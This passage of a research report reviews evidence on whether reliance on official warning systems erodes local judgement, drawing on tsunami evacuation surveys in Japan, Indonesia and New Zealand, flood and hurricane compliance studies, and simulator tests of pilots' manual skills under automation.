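Only four people blamed the forecast that was actually wrong. Even if only half of the 52 had heard it, that is about one in seven of those it could have misled.

The most common reason was local experience. Some older residents remembered the sea rising slowly in 1960, when an earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific, and they drew the wrong lesson from it. Local lore also contained errors. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Analysis of Interviews with Residents on Evacuation Behaviour* (2011, in Japanese) reports that, among 586 evacuees who had heard sayings about tsunamis as children, 81 per cent had heard that the sea always draws back first, and only 13 per cent had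 heard that a tsunami can come without this sign.

The 22 people who cited earlier warnings are harder to classify. The agency had issued 15 tsunami warnings or alerts in Japan in the preceding four years, and in many cases the waves were small or negligible. Residents who had learned to discount warnings were hardly dependent on them, but they had learned from a central system's warnings to expect a small tsunami. That is closer to mis-skilling than to any of the three losses distinguished in this inquiry.

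Trust in the forecast badly misled some people. The president of an ironworks in the city of Kamaishi heard the forecast of a 3-metre wave, reasoned that the great breakwater in the bay would stop it, and sent his employees home. The wave was 10 metres high. He told the interviewers that if he had known the truth about the forecast and the breakwater, he would have kept his staff together and taken them to the hills immediately behind the factory.

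Official information also misled people about where to go. Nearly half of interviewees (48 per cent) went first to a designated evacuation site, which planners had chosen using scenarios much smaller than the actual earthquake. In the low-lying centre of Rikuzen-Takada, about 70 people took refuge in one public building and 11 survived. But 41 per cent of the survivors moved on from their first refuge to a higher one, many of them after seeing the size of the wave. They had noticed that the official plan was wrong, knew a better action, and had just enough time to take it.

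When the survivors explained what finally made them leave, 44 named the shaking, 49 the urging or example of other people, 27 the sight of the wave, and 15 the loudspeakers or the media. The Cabinet Office found a similar pattern when it interviewed 870 evacuees that July. Among those who got away before the water reached them, 48 per cent gave the shaking as a reason for leaving and 16 per cent the warning. The Cabinet Office also found that 79 per cent of those who heard the major tsunami warning felt they had to leave, so the warning was useful when it got through.

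People relied more on the warning where tsunamis were less familiar. *Fact-Finding about the Evacuation from the Unexpectedly Large Tsunami* (Goto, Mikami and Nakabayashi, 2012) compared Yamada, a fishing town that destructive tsunamis had hit three times in 115 years, with the flat coast of Ishinomaki, where nearly all the drills had been for earthquakes and fires. In Yamada, 54 per cent of evacuees said the shaking had prompted them to leave and 10 per cent said the warning had. In Ishinomaki, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. The comparison suggests that people in Ishinomaki had never had much reason to learn about tsunamis, and that the warning partly made up for this. That is a simpler explanation than the one the Ishinomaki figures might suggest on their own, that warnings had weakened people's own judgement.

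Ando and colleagues estimate that 95 to 97 per cent of people in the worst-hit areas of north-east Japan's coast survived. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, the 2004 tsunami killed 11 to 27 per cent. They credit the difference to the common knowledge in north-east Japan that tsunamis follow earthquakes, which casts doubt on the claim that the population there had lost its competence.

### Why villages by the sea lost fewer people

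Yun and Hamada (2014), in *Influencing Factors on the Fatality Rate*, found that death rates in the 2011 tsunami rose with the height of the wave and the speed of its arrival. The wave reaches villages on the shore sooner and higher, so they should lose more people than villages farther inland, all else being equal. But Takahashi and Matsuta (2015), in *What Differentiated Local Casualties Caused by the Tsunami?*, found large differences in mortality between villages with the same level of building damage, often with higher death rates farther inland. Villages with high death rates lay on coastal plains or in valleys some distance from the sea, while those with low death rates tended to be close to it, often facing a small bay.

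Goto and colleagues found the same pattern in the area they mapped. Few people died beside the sea or the river mouth, where residents knew the risk and left quickly. Many died at the foot of the hills, on slightly higher ground that earlier tsunamis had not reached.

In Rikuzen-Takada, the district of Takada lost about 16 per cent of its people and neighbouring Hirota about 2 per cent, although waves of 12 to 15 metres struck both. People in Hirota can see the sea from almost everywhere, and 16 of the 20 survivors interviewed there had run uphill as soon as the shaking stopped. In Takada, buildings and breakwaters hid the sea, and several survivors said they had not realized how close it was.

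Geography explains some of this, regardless of what residents knew. Hirota lies between the shore and the hills, so its people had a short climb, while Takada spreads over a wide lowland and its shelters were there. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Katada's fear, because both kinds of village had lived under the same national warning service for decades. If that service erodes local judgement, it had not done so where people could see the water every day.

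### A warning without numbers

The agency changed its warnings in March 2013. When it suspects it has underestimated an earthquake of around magnitude 8 or more, it now assumes the largest one expected in that area, and its first warning describes the wave as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height in metres. Height estimates follow about 15 minutes later. It has also stopped announcing small early measurements while a serious warning is in force. In 2011 it had reported a first wave of 0.2 metres, which may have persuaded some people that they could stay where they were.

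The experts Cyranoski interviewed disagreed about the draft. Fumihiko Imamura, a tsunami specialist who sat on the working group, thought it wise to drop the numbers for the biggest earthquakes. Koji Fujima of the National Defence Academy doubted that it would help people to hear within three minutes that a huge wave was coming, since they could not tell from this whether it would top their sea wall or where they would be safe. He would have preferred to wait a few minutes for a better forecast.

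In Ando's interviews, four people mentioned the problem that the redesign directly addresses, and 22 mentioned one that it could make worse. An agency that assumes the worst will overestimate more often, and people who see a modest wave after a "Huge" warning learn to discount the next warning. The risk is limited because the rule applies only to very large earthquakes, which are rare. Other changes may matter more. *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake* (South China Morning Post, 2016) reports that the city of Iwaki now sends warnings to every mobile phone in the area. These should reach many people who would have heard nothing in 2011. The agency has also given schools videos that teach people to leave on their own judgement, without waiting for its warnings.

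### The schools of Kamaishi

Katada had been trying to teach that. In 2004 he began working with schools in Kamaishi, where a tsunami in 1896 had killed 4,000 of the 6,500 inhabitants. The children knew this history, but when he asked where they would run, they said they would not run, because there was a big breakwater. They also told him that their fathers and grandfathers ignored tsunami warnings.

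In 2006 an earthquake off the distant Kuril Islands set off a tsunami alarm, and fewer than 10 per cent of the pupils evacuated. The schools then set aside about ten hours a year for disaster lessons, according to *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, by the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta. Katada gave the children three rules: distrust assumptions, do everything you can, and be the first to leave. He walked the route to school with some classes and marked places to run to. He also told them that the official hazard map was based on the 1896 tsunami and asked whether the next one would be the same. *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* (Katada and Kanai, 2016) calls this "attitude-oriented" education, as opposed to lessons that frighten children or only give them facts.

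On 11 March 2011 the pupils of Kamaishi Higashi Junior High School ran out shouting that a tsunami was coming. The children of the primary school next door had gathered on its third floor because the map put the school outside the flood zone. When their teachers saw the older pupils running, they sent the children after them. About 600 children reached the designated refuge, a home for the elderly some 700 metres away. A local resident noticed the cliff behind it was crumbling, so the group went on to a care home higher up. When they saw the force of the wave, they climbed again. The water stopped just short of the care home.

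More than 1,000 people in Kamaishi died or went missing, including only five of the city's roughly 3,000 primary and junior high school pupils. In Wedge (2011), Katada writes about one of the five, a girl who went to help an elderly neighbour, as he had taught her, and died when an aftershock toppled a chest of drawers. He refused to call the programme a success. Two years later he told the Government of Japan (2013) that he had been reluctant to speak of a "miracle", but was starting to accept the term because it would help people remember what the children did.

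It is uncertain how much the lessons contributed. The two earthquakes were very different, so the rise from under 10 per cent to nearly everyone may not be due to the lessons alone. The 2011 earthquake was the strongest that almost anyone on that coast had felt, and it would have emptied many schools even without the lessons. It also struck during school hours, when teachers could lead children out together. The survival figure covers every pupil in the city, but Ando and colleagues estimate that only about 7,300 of its 39,600 residents lived in the most heavily flooded area. Children did better than adults elsewhere too. In the six cities that Ando and colleagues studied, children made up about 12 per cent of the people living in the flooded zones and 5 per cent of the dead.

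The details are more persuasive than the total. Children and teachers left a school that the map had marked as safe, then a refuge that the city had designated, each time after someone there had noticed something the planners had not. At another school, Kamaishi Elementary, most of the pupils had already gone home. They all survived too, including one who helped his grandmother escape.

A neighbourhood in Yamada allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. Goto and colleagues identify five communities on the same stretch of shore that should have met waves of similar strength. One of them had drawn its own hazard map, listed the residents who would need help and held its own drills, some at night. It lost 3.9 per cent of its people, while the other four together lost 8.3 per cent. The town had chosen this community as a model area, perhaps because it was already well organized, so the drills may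 not fully explain its lower losses. Both cases suggest that people can build local competence while living under a central warning system, but neither can show that the system had eroded that competence beforehand.

### Simeulue and the song about the sea

On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, residents had local knowledge but no official warnings. A tsunami in 1907 killed a large part of the population, and families have told the story ever since, often in lullabies and other songs. They call such a wave *smong*, and the advice passed down with the word is to run to the hills after any strong shaking that lasts more than about a minute.

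The earthquake of 26 December 2004 began about 40 km from the northern tip of Simeulue, and the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system. *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that the tsunami killed seven of the island's 78,128 people. In the northern village of Langi, residents had eight minutes to reach high ground before a wave of 10 to 15 metres destroyed every house. None of the roughly 800 villagers died. A warning system that needed 15 minutes would not have helped them. Every survivor McAdoo and colleagues interviewed knew the island's story about tsunamis and what to do.

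They contrast Simeulue with Jantang, on the mainland, which by some reports lost more than half of its 10,000 people. They met only four survivors there, none of whom had connected the shaking with a tsunami. Jantang was also in a war zone. People mistook the noise of the approaching sea for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did when they heard gunfire, and rebels were known to be in the hills. On Simeulue, the hills are close to the villages, the community was close-knit, and the waves in the more populous south averaged only 3 metres. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that an Indonesian official who surveyed the island agreed that the oral history had saved countless lives, but also credited the nearby hills.

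Langi is the strongest part of the case, because nearby hills help only people who start climbing within minutes. People in Jantang had no warning service to depend on and still did not recognize the sign, so ignorance of a hazard is not by itself evidence that a central system caused that ignorance. The smong rule may also have worked better than memories of 1960 did in Japan because it covers only when to run, so people who follow it do not have to estimate how high the water will come.

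The tradition is weakening for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. In *Some people on Indonesia's Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024), a researcher told The World that many young islanders no longer care to speak the local languages of the songs that carry the advice. Some listeners also find the story less convincing than others do. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026), an ethnographic study with 35 informants, describes a man from another island who had heard about smong only from neighbours. When they ran for the hills in 2004, he walked to the shore to see whether it was true, and he survived by climbing a coconut tree. Younger informants tended to believe the story once they had seen videos of the 2004 tsunami, and they used social media to find out how strong an earthquake had been. If they start to check their phones before they run, information dependence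 would be beginning, but the study does not report that anyone has delayed for this reason.

### Survivors, hindsight and the missing baseline

Because interviewers can speak only to survivors, interviews are a poor guide to why people died. They can still describe what most people on the Japanese coast did, since most survived. Suppose that 4 in 100 residents died and that all of them had trusted the 3-metre forecast, while only 3 in 100 survivors had. Interviewers would find that hardly anyone had trusted the forecast, even though it had misled everyone who died. The four people in Ando's table therefore cannot show that the forecast didn't contribute to the deaths.

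Some researchers have tried to fill the gap in survivor interviews by asking about the dead. Goto and colleagues collected neighbours' accounts of 671 people who died in Ishinomaki, of whom about 60 per cent had stayed at home. Yun and Hamada (2012), in *Evacuation Behaviors in the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, analysed 1,153 cases that included the dead and missing. They found that the dead and missing had behaved differently from the survivors, and that evacuation was associated with a higher chance of survival. Neighbours can often say where someone was, but it is much harder for them to know whether that person stayed because of the forecast, the breakwater or a bad hip.

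Survivors also explain their actions after learning how things turned out. Ando and colleagues asked some of them what they would have done if the first warning had said 10 to 15 metres, and 30 said they would have left immediately. Katada's flood surveys are a reason for caution, because residents there said much the same about evacuation orders, but most of those who received one stayed. The reasons in Ando's table are also limited because the researchers let people talk freely and drew up their list of questions afterwards, so not everyone answered every question. The researchers also warn that their sample does not represent the whole coast.

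None of these studies measured the same communities over time, which is the most serious gap in their evidence on lost competence. Older residents told Ando and colleagues that they had grown less sensitive to tsunamis over the years. Fifty years without a destructive wave could explain that as well as fifty years of official warnings. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have needed to ask people what they would do after a long, strong earthquake, both before and after the warnings changed. The agency first included heights in metres in its forecasts in 1999, but none of these studies has interviews from before then.

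## Surveys of residents and studies of evacuation compliance

Interviews with survivors cover people who have just been through a disaster. Surveys can also include residents who have never had to flee, and can measure both how much they rely on officials and what they know. If reliance weakens local competence, the residents who rely most on officials should know least, and they should be slow to act when they can see danger but have heard nothing official.

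*The Influence of the Dependent on Government Response about Natural Disaster* (Katada, Kinoshita and Kanai, 2011) reports a questionnaire in which residents who left disaster response to the government had not looked at their flood hazard map and expected a municipal evacuation order to help them decide whether to leave. The researchers thought residents had this attitude because the government had carried out most of Japan's disaster prevention over the previous 50 years.

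The link may be real but have nothing to do with lost competence. Someone who lives on a hill has little reason to study the map and may be content to leave floods to the town hall. Answers collected at one time also cannot show how attitudes changed over 50 years. And because the map is official information, we would expect people who depended on the government for their knowledge of floods to have read it. These residents seem to have handed officials the decision to act, which is closer to deference than to deskilling, because someone can know the river well and still think the mayor should decide when to leave.

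### What New Zealanders expect to warn them

New Zealand has better figures. An earthquake just off the east coast of the North Island could send a tsunami to the nearest beaches within minutes, too soon for any official warning, so officials tell residents to act on the shaking instead of waiting. A tsunami from South America would take many hours to arrive, and nobody in New Zealand would feel the earthquake that caused it, so residents would have to rely on the official warning. To respond competently, residents need to know that both kinds of tsunami exist.

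In *Tsunami awareness and preparedness in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Dhellemmes, Leonard and colleagues (2021) analysed 874 questionnaires completed in 2015 by residents of ten coastal communities. Residents were asked how they expected to learn of a tsunami due in one hour and of one due in 12 hours. Radio and television came first both times. Close to 70 per cent expected a siren, and about half expected to feel the earthquake. Because the answers hardly differed, many people expected a siren for the one-hour tsunami, when there might be no time for one, and many expected to feel the earthquake that caused the 12-hour tsunami, even though it would be on the other side of the ocean.

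These answers do not show that people would wait for the siren. The shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so many respondents must have named several warnings, and someone who expects a siren may still leave when the ground shakes. When asked about a strong local earthquake, with no mention of a tsunami, 70 per cent said they would evacuate and at most 9 per cent said they would wait for an official warning. Delay looked like the bigger problem, since before leaving 77 per cent would collect essentials and 60 per cent would look for more information, while only 6 per cent would go at once.

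Most of these communities also had not learned to expect a siren by living with one. In *The use of sirens for tsunami warning in New Zealand*, a report for the civil defence ministry, Morris and Leonard (2013) counted 339 fixed sirens that could sound a signal but not give instructions. By their count, only two of the ten communities, Eastbourne and Westshore, were in districts that had any. Respondents in the other eight who expected a siren may have been thinking of the sirens or loudspeakers that some districts had on vehicles. If not, they were mistaken about the warning system, and sirens cannot have eroded their skill.

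Morris and Leonard list many reasons not to rely on sirens. An earthquake can cut their power, visitors may not know what they mean, and people indoors may not hear them. They cite a 2007 study from Hawaii in which most people knew about the siren tests but only 13 per cent understood what the siren meant. They also warn that people who expect a siren may be less likely to respond if it fails. They quote a 2012 report by Fraser and colleagues, which suggests that people may respond less to natural warnings as official systems grow. Katada has the same fear, and in both cases it is a prediction that no measurement supports.

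The closest thing to a measurement suggests the opposite. Dhellemmes and colleagues compared survey answers from ten communities with answers from the same communities in 2003.

| Answer | 2003 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami is one of the two hazards that worry me most | 20% | 71% |
| I would have 30 minutes or less to reach safety after a strong earthquake | 50% | about 80% |
| I don't know how long I would have | 38% | 11% |
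| I have never received information on preparing for a tsunami | 55% | 15% |

During those 12 years, tsunami sirens spread through New Zealand, often because residents asked for them, and people's knowledge also rose. The comparison cannot isolate the sirens' effect, because the government was also running education campaigns and the disasters of 2004 and 2011 had been shown on television. But it shows that a warning system can grow without reducing what people know, at least where the officials who run it also teach people to act without it.

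Living in the area for a long time was not much of a substitute for being taught about tsunamis. Among people who had arrived six to ten years earlier, 95 per cent knew that their house was in a tsunami hazard zone, compared with 88 per cent of the whole sample. Those who had lived there longest were less willing to evacuate. New Zealand has had no widespread, damaging tsunami since 1840, so long-term residents may mostly have learned from experience not to expect one.

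### The hour after the Kaikōura earthquake

On 14 November 2016 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck the north-east of the South Island and shook the ground for about two minutes. It caused a tsunami that began to reach the Wellington area within half an hour, though the largest wave there was only about 60 centimetres high. The official warning took about an hour. Until then, people on that coast had a clear natural warning sign but no instruction, so information dependence should show in how they responded.

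*Understanding the 2016 Kaikōura tsunami evacuation* (Blake, 2018) describes a survey of 409 people in Petone and Eastbourne, two suburbs near Wellington. Of these, 64 per cent thought the shaking had lasted more than a minute, and 70 per cent called it violent and severe. Either should have sent them uphill, according to the national slogan "Long or Strong, Get Gone". While 69 per cent evacuated, only 33 per cent left within ten minutes, and only 11 per cent said they left because of the earthquake.

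Most people therefore did not act on a sign they had clearly noticed. It is less clear whether they were waiting for officials. Those who left within ten minutes did so about 50 minutes before the official warning, so they cannot have been waiting for it. The 31 per cent who never left did not respond to the warning either, even with a siren. Information dependence could explain only the late departures, and some of those may have been delayed for other reasons, such as dressing children or looking for car keys.

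The earthquake also showed that surveys of intentions can predict how many people will evacuate but overestimate how quickly they will leave. Dhellemmes and colleagues find it reassuring that 70 per cent said in 2015 that they would evacuate and 69 per cent did in 2016. But 62 per cent had also said they would leave within ten minutes, about twice the share that Blake reports did so. (Dhellemmes and colleagues reverse Blake's figure, giving 33 per cent as the share who missed the ten-minute limit.) When a tsunami starts just offshore, the number of people who leave within ten minutes matters more than the number who eventually leave.

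New Zealand's officials have since repeated that their warnings have limits. The National Emergency Management Agency's *Kaikoura Earthquake and Tsunami* (2017) tells people on the coast not to wait for an official warning if an earthquake makes it hard to stand or lasts a minute or more, or if the sea suddenly rises or falls or makes loud and unusual noises. The agency's 2025 guideline, *08/25 Tsunami Evacuation*, replaces several evacuation zones with a single one, partly because people facing a local tsunami have no time to find out which zone applies.

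Earth Sciences NZ's *Science strengthening tsunami safety* (2026) summarizes a survey of more than 1,100 people. About three in four knew that a long or strong earthquake can be a tsunami warning, but about a quarter did not fully understand that they should leave immediately, and many expected a phone alert even for a tsunami from close by. In 2015, before the government had tested nationwide phone alerts, only 10 to 20 per cent expected a text message or an app to warn them. People's expectations seem to change with the technology, but nothing in these surveys suggests that they have forgotten that shaking can be a warning.

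### A tsunami that nobody felt coming

On 30 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. Shingu, a city on Japan's south coast, is about 2,800 km away, and its residents felt no marked shaking. The first official notice, a tsunami advisory, came 13 minutes after the earthquake. A more serious tsunami warning followed about an hour later, and an evacuation order more than an hour after that.

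Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed 283 residents three months later. Of the 52 who had evacuated, 81 per cent said they left because of official information. In north-east Japan in 2011, by contrast, far more people named the shaking than the warning. The Shingu residents were right to rely on officials, because they had nothing else to go on. Even someone who knew every natural warning sign would have stayed by the sea if they trusted only those signs, so the Shingu figure isn't strong evidence of dependence.

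Some people did make that mistake. Hasegawa and Takabatake mention that when the 2011 tsunami crossed the Pacific, some Californians who had felt no shaking went to the beach after the official notice to watch the waves or surf. Ohtomo and Kimura, in *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, surveyed 1,155 people who had been within 4 km of the coast in the parts of Japan under the 2025 warning. Many who stayed put said they did so because their buildings had not been damaged. Damage is a useful sign after a nearby earthquake, but an earthquake thousands of kilometres away can send a tsunami without damaging local buildings, so local competence includes knowing when one's own observations are not a guide to the danger.

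Only 18 per cent of the Shingu sample evacuated at all, so those who left because of official information made up about 15 per cent of it. Even among people who believed they were inside the tsunami flood zone, only 31 per cent left. Ohtomo and Kimura found a similar pattern, with 17 per cent evacuating during the warning, 41 per cent deliberately staying put and 41 per cent taking no action.

Staying was often reasonable. This wave measured about half a metre, while the hazard map that people in Shingu know assumes one of up to 14 metres. Of those who stayed, 54 per cent thought they were already somewhere safe. But about a fifth of those who stayed inside the zone said they had prioritised gathering information, which is closer to the waiting that worried Katada.

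People also relied less on officials when deciding to go home. The most common reason for returning, given by 37 per cent of evacuees, was that they thought the tsunami would no longer come. Another 13 per cent returned because those around them had. After a distant earthquake, later waves can be larger than the first, so a calm sea is poor evidence of safety, and residents would have done better to rely a little more on the agency.

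### Whether people do as officials say

The Shingu results raise a broader doubt about information dependence. If people relied heavily on official warnings, they would surely obey them, but research on evacuation suggests that many do not.

The largest body of this research concerns hurricanes in the United States. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of how households responded to real hurricanes with 11 studies of hypothetical ones. Consistent predictors of evacuation included official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risk area, observing storm conditions, seeing what other people were doing, and expecting to suffer badly. Storm conditions influenced Americans who had received hurricane forecasts all their lives, which suggests that forecasts had not replaced their own judgement.

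Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, looked more closely at how people combine official information with their own observations and experience. Environmental signs and past experience of hurricanes affected what households expected from the storm in much the same way as information from the National Weather Service did. Huang interprets this as people using other sources to put the official forecast in context. But official warnings also directly affected the decision to leave, regardless of what people expected the storm to do to them. Some households therefore seem to have deferred to officials without working out the danger for themselves, which saves lives when the order is right.

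These surveys and studies do not test oversight very well. People have days to compare a hurricane forecast with the sky, and the studies measure who left rather than who noticed that a forecast was wrong. All the households studied also had access to forecasts, so the results cannot show how people would have judged the storm if they had grown up without forecasts.

Japanese studies of heavy rain find even less reliance on forecasts. Takenouchi and Yamori (2020), in *Synergistic integration of detailed meteorological and community information for evacuation*, report that often fewer than 10 per cent of people evacuate in a Japanese flood. After the rains of July 2018, which left 232 people dead or missing in western Japan, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents to one survey said they had used weather information to decide whether to evacuate. When asked what they had used, 46 per cent answered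 "none in particular". A study of the 2013 landslides on the island of Izu Oshima found that about 10 per cent evacuated on the basis of weather information. Sawada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents' Awareness*, began their interviews about the 2014 rain disaster in Hiroshima from the observation that better forecasting does not always lead people to act.

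These figures count against the idea that residents pay close attention to everything the agency says. They are weaker evidence against information dependence, because surveys detect the warnings that people acted on much more easily than the absence of warnings that kept people at home. A resident who stays at home because she has received no warning on her phone has relied completely on the warning service, but she may well tell a researcher that she used no information in particular.

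Low compliance does not show that people have kept their own judgement, either. One resident may ignore the agency's warning because she has looked at the stream and disagrees, while another may ignore it without having looked at the stream or the warning. Only the first has any local competence. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask what people saw and what they thought it meant, as well as whether they left.

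### What false alarms teach

False alarms are one reason people ignore warnings, and ignoring them can be reasonable. Suppose being caught in a flood is 50 times as bad for a family as the expense and trouble of leaving home. The family should leave if the chance of a flood is above 1 in 50. If one warning in ten precedes a flood, they should leave every time. If the agency becomes so cautious that only one warning in 100 precedes a flood, they do better to stay. The agency then warns of more floods, but families ignore the warnings and are at home when a flood comes.

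This "cry wolf" effect is the opposite of information dependence, since people learn to distrust the system after false alarms. But the same family can show both. They may have stopped obeying warnings and still treat the lack of one as proof of safety, because a system that warns too often rarely misses a flood. They will then be unprepared for the few floods it does miss.

It is harder to say how strong the effect is in practice. In Ando and colleagues' study, earlier repeated warnings were one of the most common reasons survivors gave for expecting a small wave in 2011. Many of Ohtomo and Kimura's respondents thought it would probably be fine this time. Huang's review includes past unnecessary evacuations among its variables, but does not list them among the factors with strong and consistent effects on evacuation, or among the weaker ones. Hurricanes may be a special case, because an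 unnecessary evacuation often means the storm turned aside at the last moment, which people can see on the news.

### Five villages and a switch

People who evacuate in time often act on something they can see. Takenouchi and Yamori describe five Japanese communities that evacuated successfully in the floods of 2017 and 2018. In Hiraenoki, a village in the hills of Kyushu, residents left when water entered the ground floors of the houses beside a small stream. All 92 people there survived, although the flood swept several houses away.

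Hiraenoki had held no evacuation drills, and its residents showed little everyday interest in disasters. But the same stream had flooded the same houses five years earlier, and the villagers had piled up sandbags together to protect them, so everyone recognized the danger when the water rose again. They also grew persimmons together, which kept them in touch and, the researchers think, helped them remember the flood.

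The other four communities used different signs:

- In Fukiage, which had also flooded five years earlier, residents had revised their plan and acted when the river stopped behaving normally.
- In Kamiotomi, the local fire brigade recognized that the rain was unlike any before it and moved people out.
- In Kawaharada, residents heard that a landslide upstream had piled up fallen trees, and left before the flood.
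- In Takahama, which had seen no recent disaster, people noticed small oddities the day before and went.

Official weather information was available in all five places, but it seldom prompted the decision. Residents of Fukiage told the researchers that they did not need water-level data because "we can see the river from our windows." Takenouchi and Yamori sympathize but take the remark as a sign that people undervalue official information. Their interpretation is reasonable, because a river can rise after dark or from rain that fell out of sight in the hills.

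The five cases show that local competence can survive under one of the world's most elaborate forecasting services, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose places where everyone got out. Water on the ground floor is a dangerously late signal. Hiraenoki might have fared worse if the stream had risen faster, and people in another village may have waited for the same sign and drowned.

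Takenouchi and Yamori propose a "disaster response switch", a trigger that a community agrees on in advance and that links official weather information to signs residents can see. The proposal builds on *Collaboration on Local Weather Information* (2014), in which Takenouchi, Kawata and colleagues said that residents relied too much on outside information and wanted forecasters and residents to work on weather information together. In the town of the woman at her window, neighbours might agree that someone will watch the crossing stones after a heavy-rain warning, and that everyone will walk up the hill once the stones disappear.

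Much depends on how the neighbours combine the agency's warnings with the stones. Suppose the agency warns of 90 per cent of floods in time, the stones give timely notice of 80 per cent, and the two fail independently. If the neighbours leave only when both signals appear, they escape 72 per cent of floods, which is worse than relying on either alone. If they leave when either appears, they escape 98 per cent but respond to more false alarms. If each source has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on a day of heavy rain, they climb the hill needlessly on almost 10 per cent of such days under the "either" rule and almost never under the "both" rule.

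Only the "either" rule gives the residents any oversight of the agency, since under the other rule they can never act on a flood that the agency has missed. The switch also takes less skill than a fresh judgement. The couple who moved in after the warning service began could learn about the stones in an afternoon, and agreeing on the trigger beforehand means they don't have to argue about it in the rain. The trigger will not help with a danger that the neighbours did not think of when they chose it.

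### Before and after a new forecast

No study seems to have followed the same residents from before a warning system arrived until years afterwards. *Fixed Area Survey of Tsunami Evacuation Behavior in Earthquake Events* (Sato, Endo and colleagues, 2023) reports repeated surveys of coastal residents in one Japanese town between 2011 and 2022, but Japan had a tsunami warning service long before 2011. *On Effect of Hazard Map on Consciousness of Flood Disaster Prevension* (Asai, Koga and Sakakibara, 2011) reports surveys of river basin residents before and after they received a flood hazard map. This before-and-after design is right for studying warning systems, but a hazard map shows where water may go, without indicating when to leave.

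There also appear to be no studies from 2025 or 2026 of how residents respond to flood or storm forecasts made by AI. Research on older forecasts probably still applies when an AI forecast reaches people as the same phone alert from the same agency, since they may not know or care what produced it. It is less likely to apply if forecasts become much more local. When Japan's weather agency began computer forecasting in 1959, its model divided the northern hemisphere into squares about 381 km wide. Its local model now uses 2 km squares, and its maps of current rainfall use 250-metre squares, smaller than most Japanese neighbourhoods.

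Takenouchi and Yamori suggest that detailed forecasts can encourage people to wait and see. A resident who receives a forecast for her own street has less reason to check the stream than one who receives a warning for the whole district and must work out whether her street is in danger.

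## Skill tests and performance records of pilots and weather forecasters

Airline pilots and weather forecasters have worked with automated guidance for decades, long enough for slow effects on skill to appear. Their skill is also easier to measure than a resident's judgement of a stream, because an examiner can test a pilot in a simulator with the autopilot off, and a forecast office can compare yesterday's forecast with the rain that fell. Both professions depend on centralized systems, since many cockpits contain the same flight computer and a national weather model supplies guidance to forecast offices across a country.

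### What pilots could do without the computer

Pilots forget some skills much faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had declined significantly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues checked for the same difference in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation.

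Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines took tests in a NASA simulator. They had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, 73 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which guides the aircraft from one point on its route to the next. A copilot working for the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they missed 8 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on. When they flew by hand, they missed 23 per cent with the flight director, which shows the control inputs needed to follow the route, and 15 per cent without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots did worse in the missed approach, when they had to break off the landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions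 and only two in the other, but the paper's text and table differ on which condition had more misses. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots found it harder to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer, a method all of them had learned thoroughly and none still practised. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven missed or misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they did not keep checking where they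 were and what they had to do next.

For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that normally announce an instrument failure, then introduced three faults.

| Share of the 16 pilots who… | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
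| strayed off altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, which is the first step of oversight, and most of their trouble came afterwards. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings failed, no instrument in the cockpit gave a reliable speed, and 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust, although recovery from a stall usually needs both. Half the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better.

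Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds wander. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent of the time when they flew without the autopilot or the navigation computer. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But pilots who are inattentive in the simulator will also make more errors that day even if they have lost no skill, and a study of 16 people cannot separate the two explanations.

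The study also lacks a baseline, because nobody had given these pilots the same tests before they moved to automated aircraft. They may always have found it hard to diagnose a false altimeter reading. The results are consistent with automation having eroded thinking skills, but they do not measure a decline. Writers on AI have nevertheless relied heavily on them. Margondai and colleagues call aviation the "best-established template" for deskilling, and this is the only aviation study they cite for it.

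### Recent practice and hand-flying

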